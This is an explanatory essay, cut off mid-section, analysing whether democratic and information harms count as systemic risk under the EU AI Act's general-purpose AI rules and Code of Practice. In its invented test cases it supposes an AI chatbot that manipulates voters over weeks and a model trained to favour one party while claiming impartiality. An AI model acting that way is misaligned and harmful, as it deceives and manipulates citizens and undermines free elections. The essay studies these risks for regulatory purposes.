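# Whether harms to democracy and reliable information count as systemic risk for general-purpose AI

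## General-purpose AI, the EU AI Act and the harms in dispute

The EU AI Act of 2024 is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Most of it regulates particular uses of AI. The *AI Act* overview from the European Commission, the EU's executive, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and a set of high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, regardless of how people use them. It requires companies that develop the most capable of these models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which the Commission describes as risks of large-scale harm.

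Help with building chemical or biological weapons is an uncontroversial example of systemic risk, but people disagree about whether damage to elections, public debate and access to reliable information also counts. If it does, a company must look for these harms, reduce them and account for its work to a regulator that can fine it. Otherwise, they are left to platform, election and media law, or to the company's discretion.

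### Models, systems and providers

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. This is the core of the EU AI Act's definition, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. In *General-purpose AI models*, Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, contrasts such models with specialised ones that do one narrow job, such as finding faults in components on a production line.

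According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies as general-purpose AI if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations, or steps of arithmetic, and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, typically takes about this many operations. The threshold is only a rough guide, because a model above it may be too narrow to qualify and one below it may be general enough.

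As the Austrian regulator RTR points out, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on one of OpenAI's GPT models. The systemic-risk duties apply to the model, although voters interact only with the system. If a chatbot gives the wrong election date, the fault may lie in the model, in the search tool a developer connected to it, or in the web page the tool found.

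Under the Act, the provider of a model is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. The company can be based anywhere. A downstream provider builds the model into an AI system. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, as a political party does when it runs a canvassing chatbot. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers, which would exclude many of those who make fake videos of politicians for their own amusement.

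Someone who modifies another company's model rarely becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, that happens only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Adapting a free model to imitate one politician's voice would take a tiny fraction of that.

### Two tiers of duties

Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to draw up technical documentation for the authorities, give downstream providers the information they need to build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. If a model is truly free and open-source, only the copyright and training-summary duties apply, unless the model is classified as posing systemic risk. None of these duties requires a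 provider to assess how its model affects elections.

The upper tier is for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and here open-source release brings no exemption. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, providers of these models have four more duties:

- They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.
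- They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including the sources of those risks, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
- They must track serious incidents and report them to the regulator without undue delay.
- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The dispute concerns the second duty, because its reach depends on what "systemic risk" means. Article 3(65) defines the term, in brief, as risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the Union market and can spread at scale across the value chain.

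The duty to report incidents raises a smaller version of the same problem. The Act's definition of a serious incident has four branches: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Elections do not appear by name in any of them. A company whose assistant misled voters would have to rely on the fundamental rights branch to classify the incident as serious.

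Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model can enter the upper tier in two ways. The first is by having "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has these once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model. The second is by designation. The Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in the first route, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts.

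A provider whose model meets the threshold, or will meet it, must notify the European Commission within two weeks. When notifying, it can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end; otherwise they apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

The training-compute threshold is becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the figure as under review. The threshold is also not well suited to sorting models by their potential for democratic harms. Training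 compute is a fair guide to whether a model can help a chemist or a hacker, but a much poorer guide to how many people ask it about politics or whether a forger could use it.

The threshold determines which companies must do a risk assessment. The dispute over democracy and information is mostly about the separate question of which risks those companies must look for.

### The AI Office, the Code and the dates

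The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, enforces these rules, and references to it in the Act legally mean the Commission. It can demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to test it, and require a provider to correct faults or reduce risks. In serious cases, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it may require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

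The Office's resources are modest compared with its powers. Its evaluation unit has a staff of 36, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office. With so few people, the Office's choice of what to examine first will matter a good deal in practice, whatever the definition covers.

Article 55 sets out what providers must achieve but leaves open how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 describes how they can do it. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission and the member states confirmed it as an adequate way for providers to show that they comply. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while its third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to those with systemic-risk models. Every signatory of that third chapter must assess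 four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must still meet every obligation in Article 55 and convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give three dates:

- On 2 August 2025 the duties began for models that came onto the market from then on.
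- On 2 August 2026 the Commission's powers of enforcement began, fines included.
- By 2 August 2027 providers must also comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

The AI Office promised to treat signatories of the Code who had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith during the first year, which has now ended. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but, according to WSGR Data Advisor, did not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models. On 24 August, three weeks after that date, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, reports that those with systemic-risk models received additional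 questions about Article 55. The Office still prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and uses its formal powers if they fail.

### Three meanings of "count"

The claim that election harms count as systemic risk may mean that the legal definition in the EU AI Act includes them. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle that question with authority. The Act's *Recital 110*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, gives this reading some support by mentioning negative effects on democratic processes and the spread of false content. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also gives "disinformation at scale" as an example. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties of their own, and a Commission explanation does not bind a court.

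Someone who says these harms count as systemic risk may mean that providers must assess them in practice. The evidence for that would be in the Code, the reports that companies file and the questions that the AI Office asks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed the four systemic risks that the Code names, along with "threats to fundamental rights", as examples. One of the four, harmful manipulation, covers some election harms, but the examples did not mention elections, disinformation or unreliable information.

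The claim may instead be about what the law ought to require. Someone can think the law should cover disinformation while conceding that the present Act doesn't address it, and someone else can think that the Act plainly covers disinformation and that including it was a mistake.

People easily confuse the different senses in which a harm can "count" as a systemic risk. A test in which chatbots get election questions wrong is evidence that a harm exists, but it doesn't show that Article 3(65) covers that harm. The recital suggests what lawmakers had in mind, but that doesn't mean they were wise. A company's full compliance with the Code doesn't establish that the definition is limited to the risks the Code lists.

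### Information integrity and the ways to damage it

Two international bodies supply the usual definitions of information integrity. In a 2023 policy brief on digital platforms, the United Nations defined it as the accuracy, consistency and reliability of information. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, defined it more broadly in its 2024 report *Facts not Fakes*, as the result of an environment that gives people access to accurate, reliable, evidence-based and plural sources, exposes them to a variety of ideas and lets them make informed choices.

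If every newspaper in a region closed and one accurate source remained, information there would still have integrity under the definition in the UN's 2023 brief, but not under the OECD's. The UN moved towards the OECD's wider view in its 2024 *Global Principles for Information Integrity*, which call for a pluralistic information space. A definition that covers both views is the accuracy, reliability and diversity of the information people can access, together with their ability to judge its sources.

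Democratic harm is damage to elections, public debate or the institutions that depend on them. It overlaps with the loss of information integrity, but either can occur without the other. Bad medical advice from a chatbot degrades information without harming democracy. An official who loses ballot boxes damages an election even if the information available to voters is reliable.

Misinformation is false or misleading content that people share in good faith. Disinformation is false content that someone makes or spreads in order to deceive. The same message can be both, as when a troll invents the closure of a polling station and a worried neighbour forwards the news. Such content damages democracy directly when it leads people to vote on false beliefs or stay at home. Deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic, also do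 indirect damage. Reporters Without Borders warns in *AI and the Right to Information* that they breed doubt about all content, including genuine content. A politician can then dismiss a real and damaging recording as a fake.

Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement, for instance through pressure, flattery, feigned friendship or true facts selected to suit that person's fears. It need not involve any falsehood. The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who take high-stakes decisions. This is separate from the Act's ban on AI systems that manipulate people harmfully, which has applied since February 2025 and concerns particular systems and practices. If manipulation succeeds on a large scale, an election no longer reflects what voters themselves think. However, manipulation is difficult to distinguish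 from persuasion, which is the purpose of election campaigns.

Model error is false output that nobody intended. A model may invent a fact, repeat an outdated one or misread a source. Reporters Without Borders cite a test during the 2023 Swiss and German elections in which Microsoft's Copilot made mistakes in 30 percent of its answers to factual election questions, and often attributed the wrong answers to news media. The figure is too old to indicate current error rates, but the test illustrates how a false answer can gain credibility from a newspaper's reputation. Errors by a widely used model can also reach many voters in the same form. People who misremember the rules for postal votes make different mistakes, while many of those who ask the same assistant may get the same wrong answer on the same day. If that answer concerns one region or one group of voters, it can tilt an election result.

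Political bias in a model is a consistent lean in what it asserts, leaves out, refuses to discuss or presents as reasonable. It can come from the training data, from the people who rate the model's answers during training, or from a deliberate choice by the company. Each answer may be defensible on its own, which makes the lean hard for a single user to notice. The danger to democracy is that the model pushes a very large audience slightly, and always in the same direction, while that audience believes it is neutral. Measuring political bias requires a standard of neutrality, and parties do not agree on one.

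Loss of media pluralism means that fewer independent outlets survive or reach the public. When Reporters Without Borders published its recommendations, search engines and social media supplied about two thirds of the traffic to online news sites. Chatbots that answer from news content may keep readers from visiting those sites. AI companies also choose which publishers to pay for a licence, and readers may stop seeing publishers without one. About half of news publishers had by then blocked AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for journalists, presents the diversion of traffic as a risk without measuring it, but the mechanism is clear enough. An outlet that loses its income dismisses reporters, so council meetings and court cases go unreported and officials have less to fear from the next election.

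### Five test cases

Five invented cases show how differently these harms sit with the Act.

1. Two days before an election, someone uses a small open model, one that anybody can download, to make a recording in which a candidate appears to boast of buying votes. Millions hear it before the campaign can respond. This is disinformation in its most familiar form. The model is far below the 10^25 threshold, so unless the Commission designates it, nobody owes a systemic-risk assessment for it. If the model does nothing except copy voices, it may not be general-purpose at all. The Act's separate transparency rules oblige professional users to disclose deepfakes, but as Reporters Without Borders observe, malicious users can easily get round such rules with open-source tools.

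2. A chatbot that runs on one of the most advanced models talks with undecided voters, at length and over several weeks, and a measurable share of them change their vote. It remembers what each person cares about and adapts its arguments. Everything it tells them may be true. Here the harm, if it is one, does seem to grow with the capability of the model. Much turns on whether a campaign or a foreign government set the chatbot to this task or whether the effect arose without anybody's plan. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that someone intends for influencing elections, but the Omnibus has put off the requirements for that list until December 2027.

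3. A popular assistant tells several million people the wrong deadline for registering, or the wrong document to bring to the polling station. Some of them lose their vote. Nobody wanted this to happen, and the false statement is short, checkable and easy to correct once someone notices. An older and weaker model would be at least as likely to make the mistake. What turns it into a large harm is the size of the audience.

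4. A provider trains its model to favour one party. The model praises that party's record a little more warmly, raises the scandals of its rivals a little more often, and presents itself as impartial. In the other cases the provider is at worst careless. In this one it is the wrongdoer, and Article 55 makes the same company responsible for assessing the risk. An honest assessment would amount to a confession, so the AI Office's power to obtain the model and test it carries more weight here than any report the company might file.

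5. People stop visiting news sites because AI answers tell them what they want to know. The answers are accurate. Over several years the sites lose advertising income and subscribers, and many close. No single answer does any harm, no user is deceived, and several companies contribute, so that none of them could prevent the result alone. The damage may also reach the AI products in the end, since their answers about current events depend on reporters whose work somebody has to pay for.

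## Does the legal definition of systemic risk include these harms?

### Systemic risk in finance

The phrase "systemic risk" comes from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU set up the European Systemic Risk Board to oversee the financial system as a whole. The Board's founding regulation defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption to that system that could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy. An earlier academic definition, by Kaufman and Scott (2003), distinguishes the breakdown of an entire system from the breakdown of its individual parts. It treats correlation as the evidence of systemic risk, meaning that most or all of the parts fail together. A cluster of bank failures across a country meets that test, but the failure of a single bank that made bad loans does not.

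*Systemic Risk* (Schwarcz, 2008) describes the classic case, a bank run. Depositors panic and all demand their money. The bank keeps only a small fraction of deposits in cash, so it cannot pay them all and fails. Other banks that have lent to it or hold balances with it lose money, and some of them also fail. In the United States, about two thousand banks a year failed between 1930 and 1933. Schwarcz similarly defines systemic risk as the risk that an economic shock sets off a chain of failures or heavy losses among markets or financial institutions, making capital more expensive or harder to get.

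Under that definition, hardly any election harm could be systemic, because the harm must ultimately affect the price or supply of capital. Schwarcz insists that the definition is economic rather than political, and warns against uncritically calling any large failure systemic after it happens.

Other fields use the term more loosely. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, compared definitions from finance, nuclear safety, climate research and the study of complex systems, and drew four dimensions from them:

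- Scale: the harm reaches a large part of the system.
- Collective harm: the damage can exceed the sum of individual injuries, because an institution or a social function stops working.
- Irreversibility: the damage lasts, and perhaps nobody can undo it.
- Complexity: effects cascade through connected parts in ways that nobody can fully predict.

### Slow erosion and sudden collapse

Suppose people trust the news a little less each year because they meet more and more plausible falsehoods. The harm is large, collective and hard to reverse, but it lacks a cascade, because no shock starts it and no institution brings down the next one as it fails. In Schwarcz's terms, it looks closer to *systematic* risk, which nearly everyone in a market shares and nobody can diversify away, such as the risk of an ordinary downturn.

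Kaufman and Scott's test is easier to meet, because correlation is enough. If millions of people ask one model the same question and get the same false answer, their mistakes are correlated, as bank failures are in a crisis, even though no mistake causes another. Hacker and colleagues describe this as a monoculture, in which hundreds of products depend on one model, so a single fault appears in all of them at once.

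It can also be argued that the slow erosion of trust is part of the cascade. A bank run is a collapse of trust, and it spreads only where banks are already fragile. Similarly, a forged recording of a candidate does limited damage if voters believe the newspaper that exposes it the next morning, and much more if they believe no newspaper. Eroded trust would then be the equivalent of fragile banks, and the forgery would be the shock. This is plausible, but it is a hypothesis about public opinion, and there are no records of trust comparable to the lending records that bank supervisors can use to trace who has lent what to whom.

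Hacker and colleagues apply their four dimensions of systemic risk and conclude that false AI output generally counts as systemic once it pollutes public information on a large scale. They don't count a single grave error, such as ChatGPT's false claim that a Norwegian man was involved in the murder of children. Their framework is broader than any of the finance definitions, partly because they drew on so many fields to build it.

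Another argument for regulation from finance doesn't depend on cascades. Schwarcz compares systemic risk to the overgrazing of a common pasture, because no single firm has enough incentive to limit a danger that falls mostly on others. The same holds for a company whose chatbot answers questions using news reports. The company gains the user and bears only a small share of the harm when a newsroom closes.

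The EU's definition of systemic risk does not require a chain reaction, and in court that definition matters more than the concept's history. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act ends its list of risks with an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city or community. Listing this as one item among many would be unnecessary if every systemic risk had to be a chain reaction.

### The elements of Article 3(65)

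The definition in Article 3(65) has three elements, and a risk must satisfy all of them:

1. The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
2. It has "a significant impact on the Union market". The impact can come from the reach of the models, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
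3. It can spread at scale across the value chain, which is the route from a model's developer, through the companies that build products on it, to the people who use them.

The definition does not name democracy, but harms to democracy can count as harms to "fundamental rights" or "society as a whole". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe the Act's aim as protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, "including democracy and the rule of law". It is therefore fairly easy to show that a lost or distorted election is the right kind of harm, but harder to show that it meets the definition's other conditions.

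The third element, spread through the value chain, raises the fewest difficulties, but it separates harms that look alike. A false statement about voting rules spreads down the value chain because every product built on the model may repeat it, while a fake video spreads mostly from one social media user to the next. Hacker and colleagues call these vertical and horizontal spread, and read the Act as concerned with the vertical kind. The wording requires only that a risk *can* spread in this way, so a provider need not wait until it has.

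Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission does not regard this level as fixed. As the best models improve, the threshold rises, so a model can fall below it without changing. If forty million people still ask that model about politics, it poses the same danger to an election as before. Hacker and colleagues criticise the definition for this reason and call it a moving target.

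Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the same capabilities also determine which models belong to the class with extra duties. The Commission normally treats the capabilities as sufficient, but Hacker and colleagues think a model must also present a systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65). Otherwise, they argue, a top model with near-perfect guardrails would count as dangerous.

The Commission has rejected that example. It does not remove a model from the class because of safeguards, whether in place or planned. The model still poses the risk, and the safeguards belong in the provider's plan for reducing it. So a company cannot leave the regime by training its chatbot to refuse political questions, but it can present the refusals as a mitigation if it shows that they work.

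### What makes a risk "specific"

Most of the disagreement over elections and information is about what the word "specific" means. Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings, which can be called the category reading, the level reading and the shared-capability reading.

On the category reading, a risk is systemic only if it is of a type that only the most advanced models present. This is close to the everyday sense of "specific", and the Commission comes near it when it describes systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models. Disinformation would not qualify, because much older models can write it. But older models can also help with cyberattacks and, to some degree, bioterrorism, so those risks would be excluded too. Article 55 would then govern almost nothing, and a court would be reluctant to adopt such a definition.

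On the level reading, a type of risk can be systemic even if weaker models also pose it, as long as it is significantly greater in the most advanced ones. Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so it is natural to ask whether that combination rises with capability. Recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing with model capabilities, which also suggests a difference of degree. On this reading, biological weapons qualify even though older models can reproduce textbook information, because the test is how much more a new model helps an attacker.

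Hacker and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that a very large risk does not count if it is roughly equal in old and new models. The Act also sets no numerical threshold for a significant increase and does not specify which model to compare with. If a provider compares each model only with its immediate predecessor, each increase in risk may look small even when the total increase over five models is large.

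On the shared-capability reading, the risk has to arise from something the most advanced models can do, even if weaker models can do it too. Writing fluent text and generating images would qualify. Nearly every harm to information would then meet this requirement, and the list in Recital 110 would be easy to explain. The definition of high-impact capabilities also gives this reading some support, since it includes capabilities that only match those of the most advanced models.

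The objection to this reading is that it makes the words "high-impact" redundant. Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which are sensible measures of advanced skill but would be an odd way to measure the ability to write a paragraph. Recital 111 of the AI Act describes the thresholds as strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk, which also assumes that risk rises with capability. Hacker and colleagues prefer the more open reading as policy but conclude that the level reading prevails in law. Their conclusion is more credible because it goes against their own preference.

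The Commission's guidelines do not settle the matter. Their passages on classification mention neither elections nor disinformation. The guidelines advise a provider that disputes its model's classification to submit benchmark results and details such as the model's size, training techniques and expected use of tools. This advice treats capability as an overall level of performance rather than a list of separate skills, which best fits the level reading.

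The guidelines bind nobody outside the Commission, but they can settle a question that the Act leaves open. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened with ESM3, a model that designs proteins and might help someone develop a biological weapon. ESM3 could be called general-purpose under the Act's text, but it fails the Commission's rough test because it does not generate language, images or video, even though its smallest version used about ten times the computation the test requires. If the Commission published an equally firm view on what "specific" means, most providers would probably follow it long before a court ruled.

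### Whether reach makes a risk specific

The level reading also leaves the problem that a model's danger to voters depends heavily on how many of them use it. This matters more for information than for weapons. Suppose an older model gives the wrong registration deadline to 10 percent of the one million people who ask, and a newer model gives it to 2 percent of 20 million. The error rate falls by four fifths, but the number of misled voters rises from 100,000 to 400,000.

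Whether the risk went up depends on whether one counts the voters reached or only the model's capabilities. Recital 110 says systemic risk increases with reach as well as capability, which favours counting the voters. Article 3(65) suggests otherwise, because it requires the risk to be specific to a model's capabilities and mentions reach only as a source of market impact. A large audience often results from marketing, a low price or preinstallation on new phones, rather than from a capability.

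Hacker and colleagues do not treat discrimination and false answers quite consistently. They accept large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk under the Act, partly because the most advanced models are more widely used and more trusted. They see "a narrow road" at best to including false answers, since error rates fall as models improve. But wider use and greater trust also make false answers more harmful. They do mention that a better model may state an error more convincingly and attach sources that look right, so that people are more likely to act on it. Persuasive errors at least result from the model's capabilities, which may not be true of the size of its audience.

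Finance offers some support for considering a model's reach when judging systemic risk. In 1998, American authorities feared that the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management would bring down other institutions. Schwarcz attributes the danger to the size of the fund's exposure to those institutions, not to its being a hedge fund. A model that half a country consults is exposed in a similar sense, whatever its benchmark scores. But this is an argument about what systemic risk ought to mean, and a court would start from the legislation's wording.

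### What counts as an impact on the Union market

The requirement of "a significant impact on the Union market" can mean an economic impact, such as lost income, distorted competition or disrupted trade. The Act grew out of product safety law, and the EU adopted it under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules to support the internal market. The definition of systemic risk in the European Systemic Risk Board's regulation also mentions the internal market. On this reading, a provider could admit that its model misled voters but deny that this was a systemic risk, because nobody lost money.

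Hacker and colleagues reject this as outdated. They propose a definition of the market that goes beyond buying and selling, as a space that law creates and regulates, with fundamental rights among its basic rules. Under this definition, serious damage to those rights is damage to the market. They argue that the Act's wording allows the impact to arise from negative effects on fundamental rights, and that its other chapters cover many matters remote from commerce. The Digital Services Act rests on the same treaty article but has no market condition, so the treaty did not require an economic definition.

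That comparison can also support the narrower reading. If legislators could have left out the market condition but chose to include it, it should limit the definition. It would limit very little if every serious harm to rights automatically counted as an impact on the market. Hacker and colleagues concede that the text is not conclusive and that a provider's critics would still have to show a separate market impact. They also want a future revision to delete the condition, which would be less urgent if the broad reading were secure.

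A reading between the two seems to fit the text better than either. Market impact remains a separate requirement, but it can result from another kind of harm. A pandemic counts because of its effects on public health, and a provider would not have to calculate lost trade before taking it seriously. Similarly, an election that half the population refuses to accept would unsettle investment, public contracts and the currency. Severe harm to democracy would therefore qualify even if "market" keeps its ordinary meaning. Local or short-lived harm would not qualify, nor would an injustice to a few thousand voters that changed no result.

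### The weight of Recital 110

Recital 110 is the best evidence that lawmakers had elections and information in mind. It lists effects on democratic processes, the spread of false content, and the facilitation of disinformation that threatens democratic values. It also includes model reliability among the conditions that influence systemic risk, which is relevant to unintended errors. The list of risks is open, so a harm it doesn't mention, such as the loss of news outlets, could still count.

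Recitals guide interpretation but create no duties, and under the settled case law of the Court of Justice, nobody can rely on one to interpret a provision in a way that clearly contradicts its wording. Recital 110 can therefore help a court choose between readings that the wording of Article 3(65) allows, but it cannot make a risk systemic if the risk fails the definition under all of them.

Within that limit, it counts heavily against the category reading, because most of its own examples would be mistakes under that reading. It also makes the purely economic reading of "Union market" harder to defend, because it treats effects on democratic processes as systemic risks without mentioning any commercial consequence. Its statement that risks increase with capability favours the level reading, but its inclusion of false content without further condition favours the shared-capability reading.

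The recital describes risks that advanced models *could* pose. Disinformation can qualify as a systemic risk, just as chemical risks can, but a particular instance must still meet the three elements. Harm to democracy can therefore fall within the definition, but the recital does not support the claim that a provider must assess all such harm, however small or unrelated to what its model can do.

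### The negotiators' letter of March 2025

In March 2025, eight of the people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, about a draft of the Code that had just made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. They considered this a rewriting of the law. The eight were the member who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, six who had followed it for their party groups, and the Spanish politician who had led the talks for the national governments. Their party groups ranged from the centre-right to the Greens.

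They began from the Act's purpose, which is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law. This is accurate, and the Commission describes the purpose the same way. A statement of purpose helps readers interpret unclear words, but it does not mean that each duty in the Act must serve every one of these goals, because the Act pursues them through separate bans, rules for high-risk systems, transparency rules and a chapter on general-purpose models.

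Article 3(65) lists harms to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, but only as ways in which a risk can come to have a significant impact on the market. The risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities and able to spread across the value chain. A risk to democracy that lacks either feature does not meet the definition. The argument that the definition settles the matter by listing these harms overlooks those two requirements.

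In the letter, the negotiators mainly charge that the Code's drafters confused the criteria for deciding which models the rules cover with the risks that providers of those models must assess. In their view, capability and reach matter only for deciding coverage. They argue, by analogy with the Digital Services Act, that once a model is covered, its provider must assess all risks to health, safety, rights and society, regardless of severity or significance.

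This is a sensible way to design a law, and Hacker and colleagues recommend much the same. A legislator who wants to spare small companies or give regulators a clear line can limit who has duties without treating other models as harmless. But Hacker and colleagues attribute the confusion to the Act, while the negotiators blamed the Code. The words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" are in the Act's definition of systemic risk, not only in its rules on which models it covers. A court would have to read those words very loosely to reach the negotiators' result.

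Article 51 gives some reason to read the definition broadly. The Commission can designate a model that has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of the most advanced models. It might, for example, designate a mediocre model because schools and public offices across Europe depend on it. If the only systemic risks were those specific to the most advanced capabilities, the provider would have to assess risks that its model by definition does not have. Courts try to avoid readings that leave a provision without effect, so the definition must allow for risks that come from wide use, at least for models designated because of their impact.

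The Commission's position is awkward. It reasons that a model without high-impact capabilities presents no systemic risk, because systemic risks are specific to those capabilities, yet it accepts that it could later designate a model it had released from the systemic-risk class. Recital 111 adds to the difficulty by treating a model's significant impact on the internal market "due to its reach" as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. The negotiators' distinction between coverage and risk therefore has some basis, even though Article 3(65) does not reflect it.

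Finally, the letter correctly argued that a code of practice may not narrow the law. It cited case law that bars the legislature from delegating essential rules. A simpler reason is that a voluntary code written by independent experts has no power to amend the Act. It is only one way to show compliance with the duties the Act sets. Under Article 56(6), as amended in 2026, the Commission assesses whether codes cover the obligations in Articles 53 and 55.

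But a code that leaves out a risk narrows the law only if the law covered that risk. Someone who accepts the level reading can say that the definition never included the omitted risks, or that nobody had shown that advanced models increase them. The argument from the limits of a code therefore depends on the argument about coverage and risk.

The signatories' recollection of what they agreed has some historical value but much less legal weight. Only one of the eight had represented the national governments, and Parliament and the Council adopted a text, not the negotiators' understanding of it. The legislators have since had an opportunity to clear up the dispute. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, revised one definition in Article 3 and added two on company size, but left the definition of systemic risk unchanged.

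### The test cases under each reading

Whether the five invented cases meet the definition depends on how one reads each of its elements. None qualifies under the category reading, because older models or simpler tools can produce each harm to some extent. The table shows the results under the other readings. It assumes that each case involves an upper-tier model, although the forged recording as first described does not.

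| Case | Greater risk in the most advanced models? | Capability present in those models? | Economic impact? | Impact on rights or society? | Spread through the value chain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged recording | Probably not | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful |
| Persuasive chatbot | Yes, if persuasion improves with capability | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong voting deadline | Only if reach or credibility counts | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
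| Partisan model | Uncertain | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Closing news sites | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |

The forged recording is the example most people think of first, but it has the weakest case for counting as systemic risk. A small open model made it. If that model can only turn text into speech, the Commission's guidelines do not treat it as general-purpose, however much computation went into it, so the Commission could not designate it as posing systemic risk. A provider of a top model with a voice feature might have to consider forgery under the shared-capability reading, but under the level reading it could answer that its model adds little to what a forger can already download.

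Of the cases of direct interference with voters, the persuasive chatbot is the strongest candidate for systemic risk. It remembers each person's concerns and adapts its arguments, and these abilities plausibly improve from one generation of models to the next. If experiments confirm that they do, the case passes the level reading. It also meets the broad reading of the market condition, because a free vote is a matter of fundamental rights. It might fail a strictly economic reading, because the campaign may change who governs without measurably affecting trade. Everything the chatbot tells people may be true, but that does not rule the case out, because the definition does not require deception.

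The wrong deadline easily meets the definition if shared capabilities are enough and "market" has its broad sense. It is harder to fit if either assumption is wrong. Better models make fewer such mistakes, so the provider can argue that progress reduces the risk. Its critics have to reply that people are more likely to believe a better model, or that the size of the audience should count. They would also have to show that the model is at fault, since a search tool or an outdated web page may have supplied the date. Even a reader who accepts that reach counts may doubt that a few thousand lost votes have a significant impact on the Union market, unless they decide an election.

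The danger from the partisan model starts with a decision by the company. A provider can tilt a weak model as easily as a strong one, which counts against specificity. But a more capable model may be better at keeping each answer defensible while the overall lean remains. Research on bias against social groups hints at this. Hacker and colleagues cite a study in which implicit bias grew with model size in two families of models, though they describe the findings overall as mixed, and a result about race or sex may not hold for political parties. The case fits the requirement of spread better than any other, because every company that builds on the model passes the lean on to its own users, often without knowing. The eight negotiators included this danger among those they named, warning of providers that adopt more extreme political positions.

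The closing of news sites fits the definition surprisingly well, although it looks less like a public danger than the other harms. Publishers lose income, so there is an economic impact on any reading. The harm probably grows with capability, because better answers give people less reason to visit the source. It is less clear that the harm spreads across the value chain. The answers spread through many products, but the damage falls on publishers, who supply the chain or are outside it. Several companies also cause the harm together. Article 3(65) refers to models in the plural and does not require one model to be responsible, but Article 55 places the duty on each provider separately. Each provider could find that its own model takes only a small share of the traffic and accurately report that its contribution was not significant.

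## What providers must assess under the Code of Practice

A provider needs to know what to test before it releases a model, so it cannot wait for a court to interpret Article 3(65). *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) gives it a procedure for deciding. The Code sets out ten commitments for signatories with systemic-risk models, from listing possible dangers to reporting serious incidents. Every such signatory must assess four specified risks, but whether it must also assess harms to elections or reliable information depends largely on its own analysis.

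The company first writes a Safety and Security Framework describing how it will assess risks and decide whether they are acceptable. The framework must be ready at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The company then carries out a full assessment of the model before release. Afterwards it keeps running lighter tests and monitoring how people use the model, and it repeats the full assessment if something important changes, such as the tools the model can use.

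### The four fixed risks and the provider's own list

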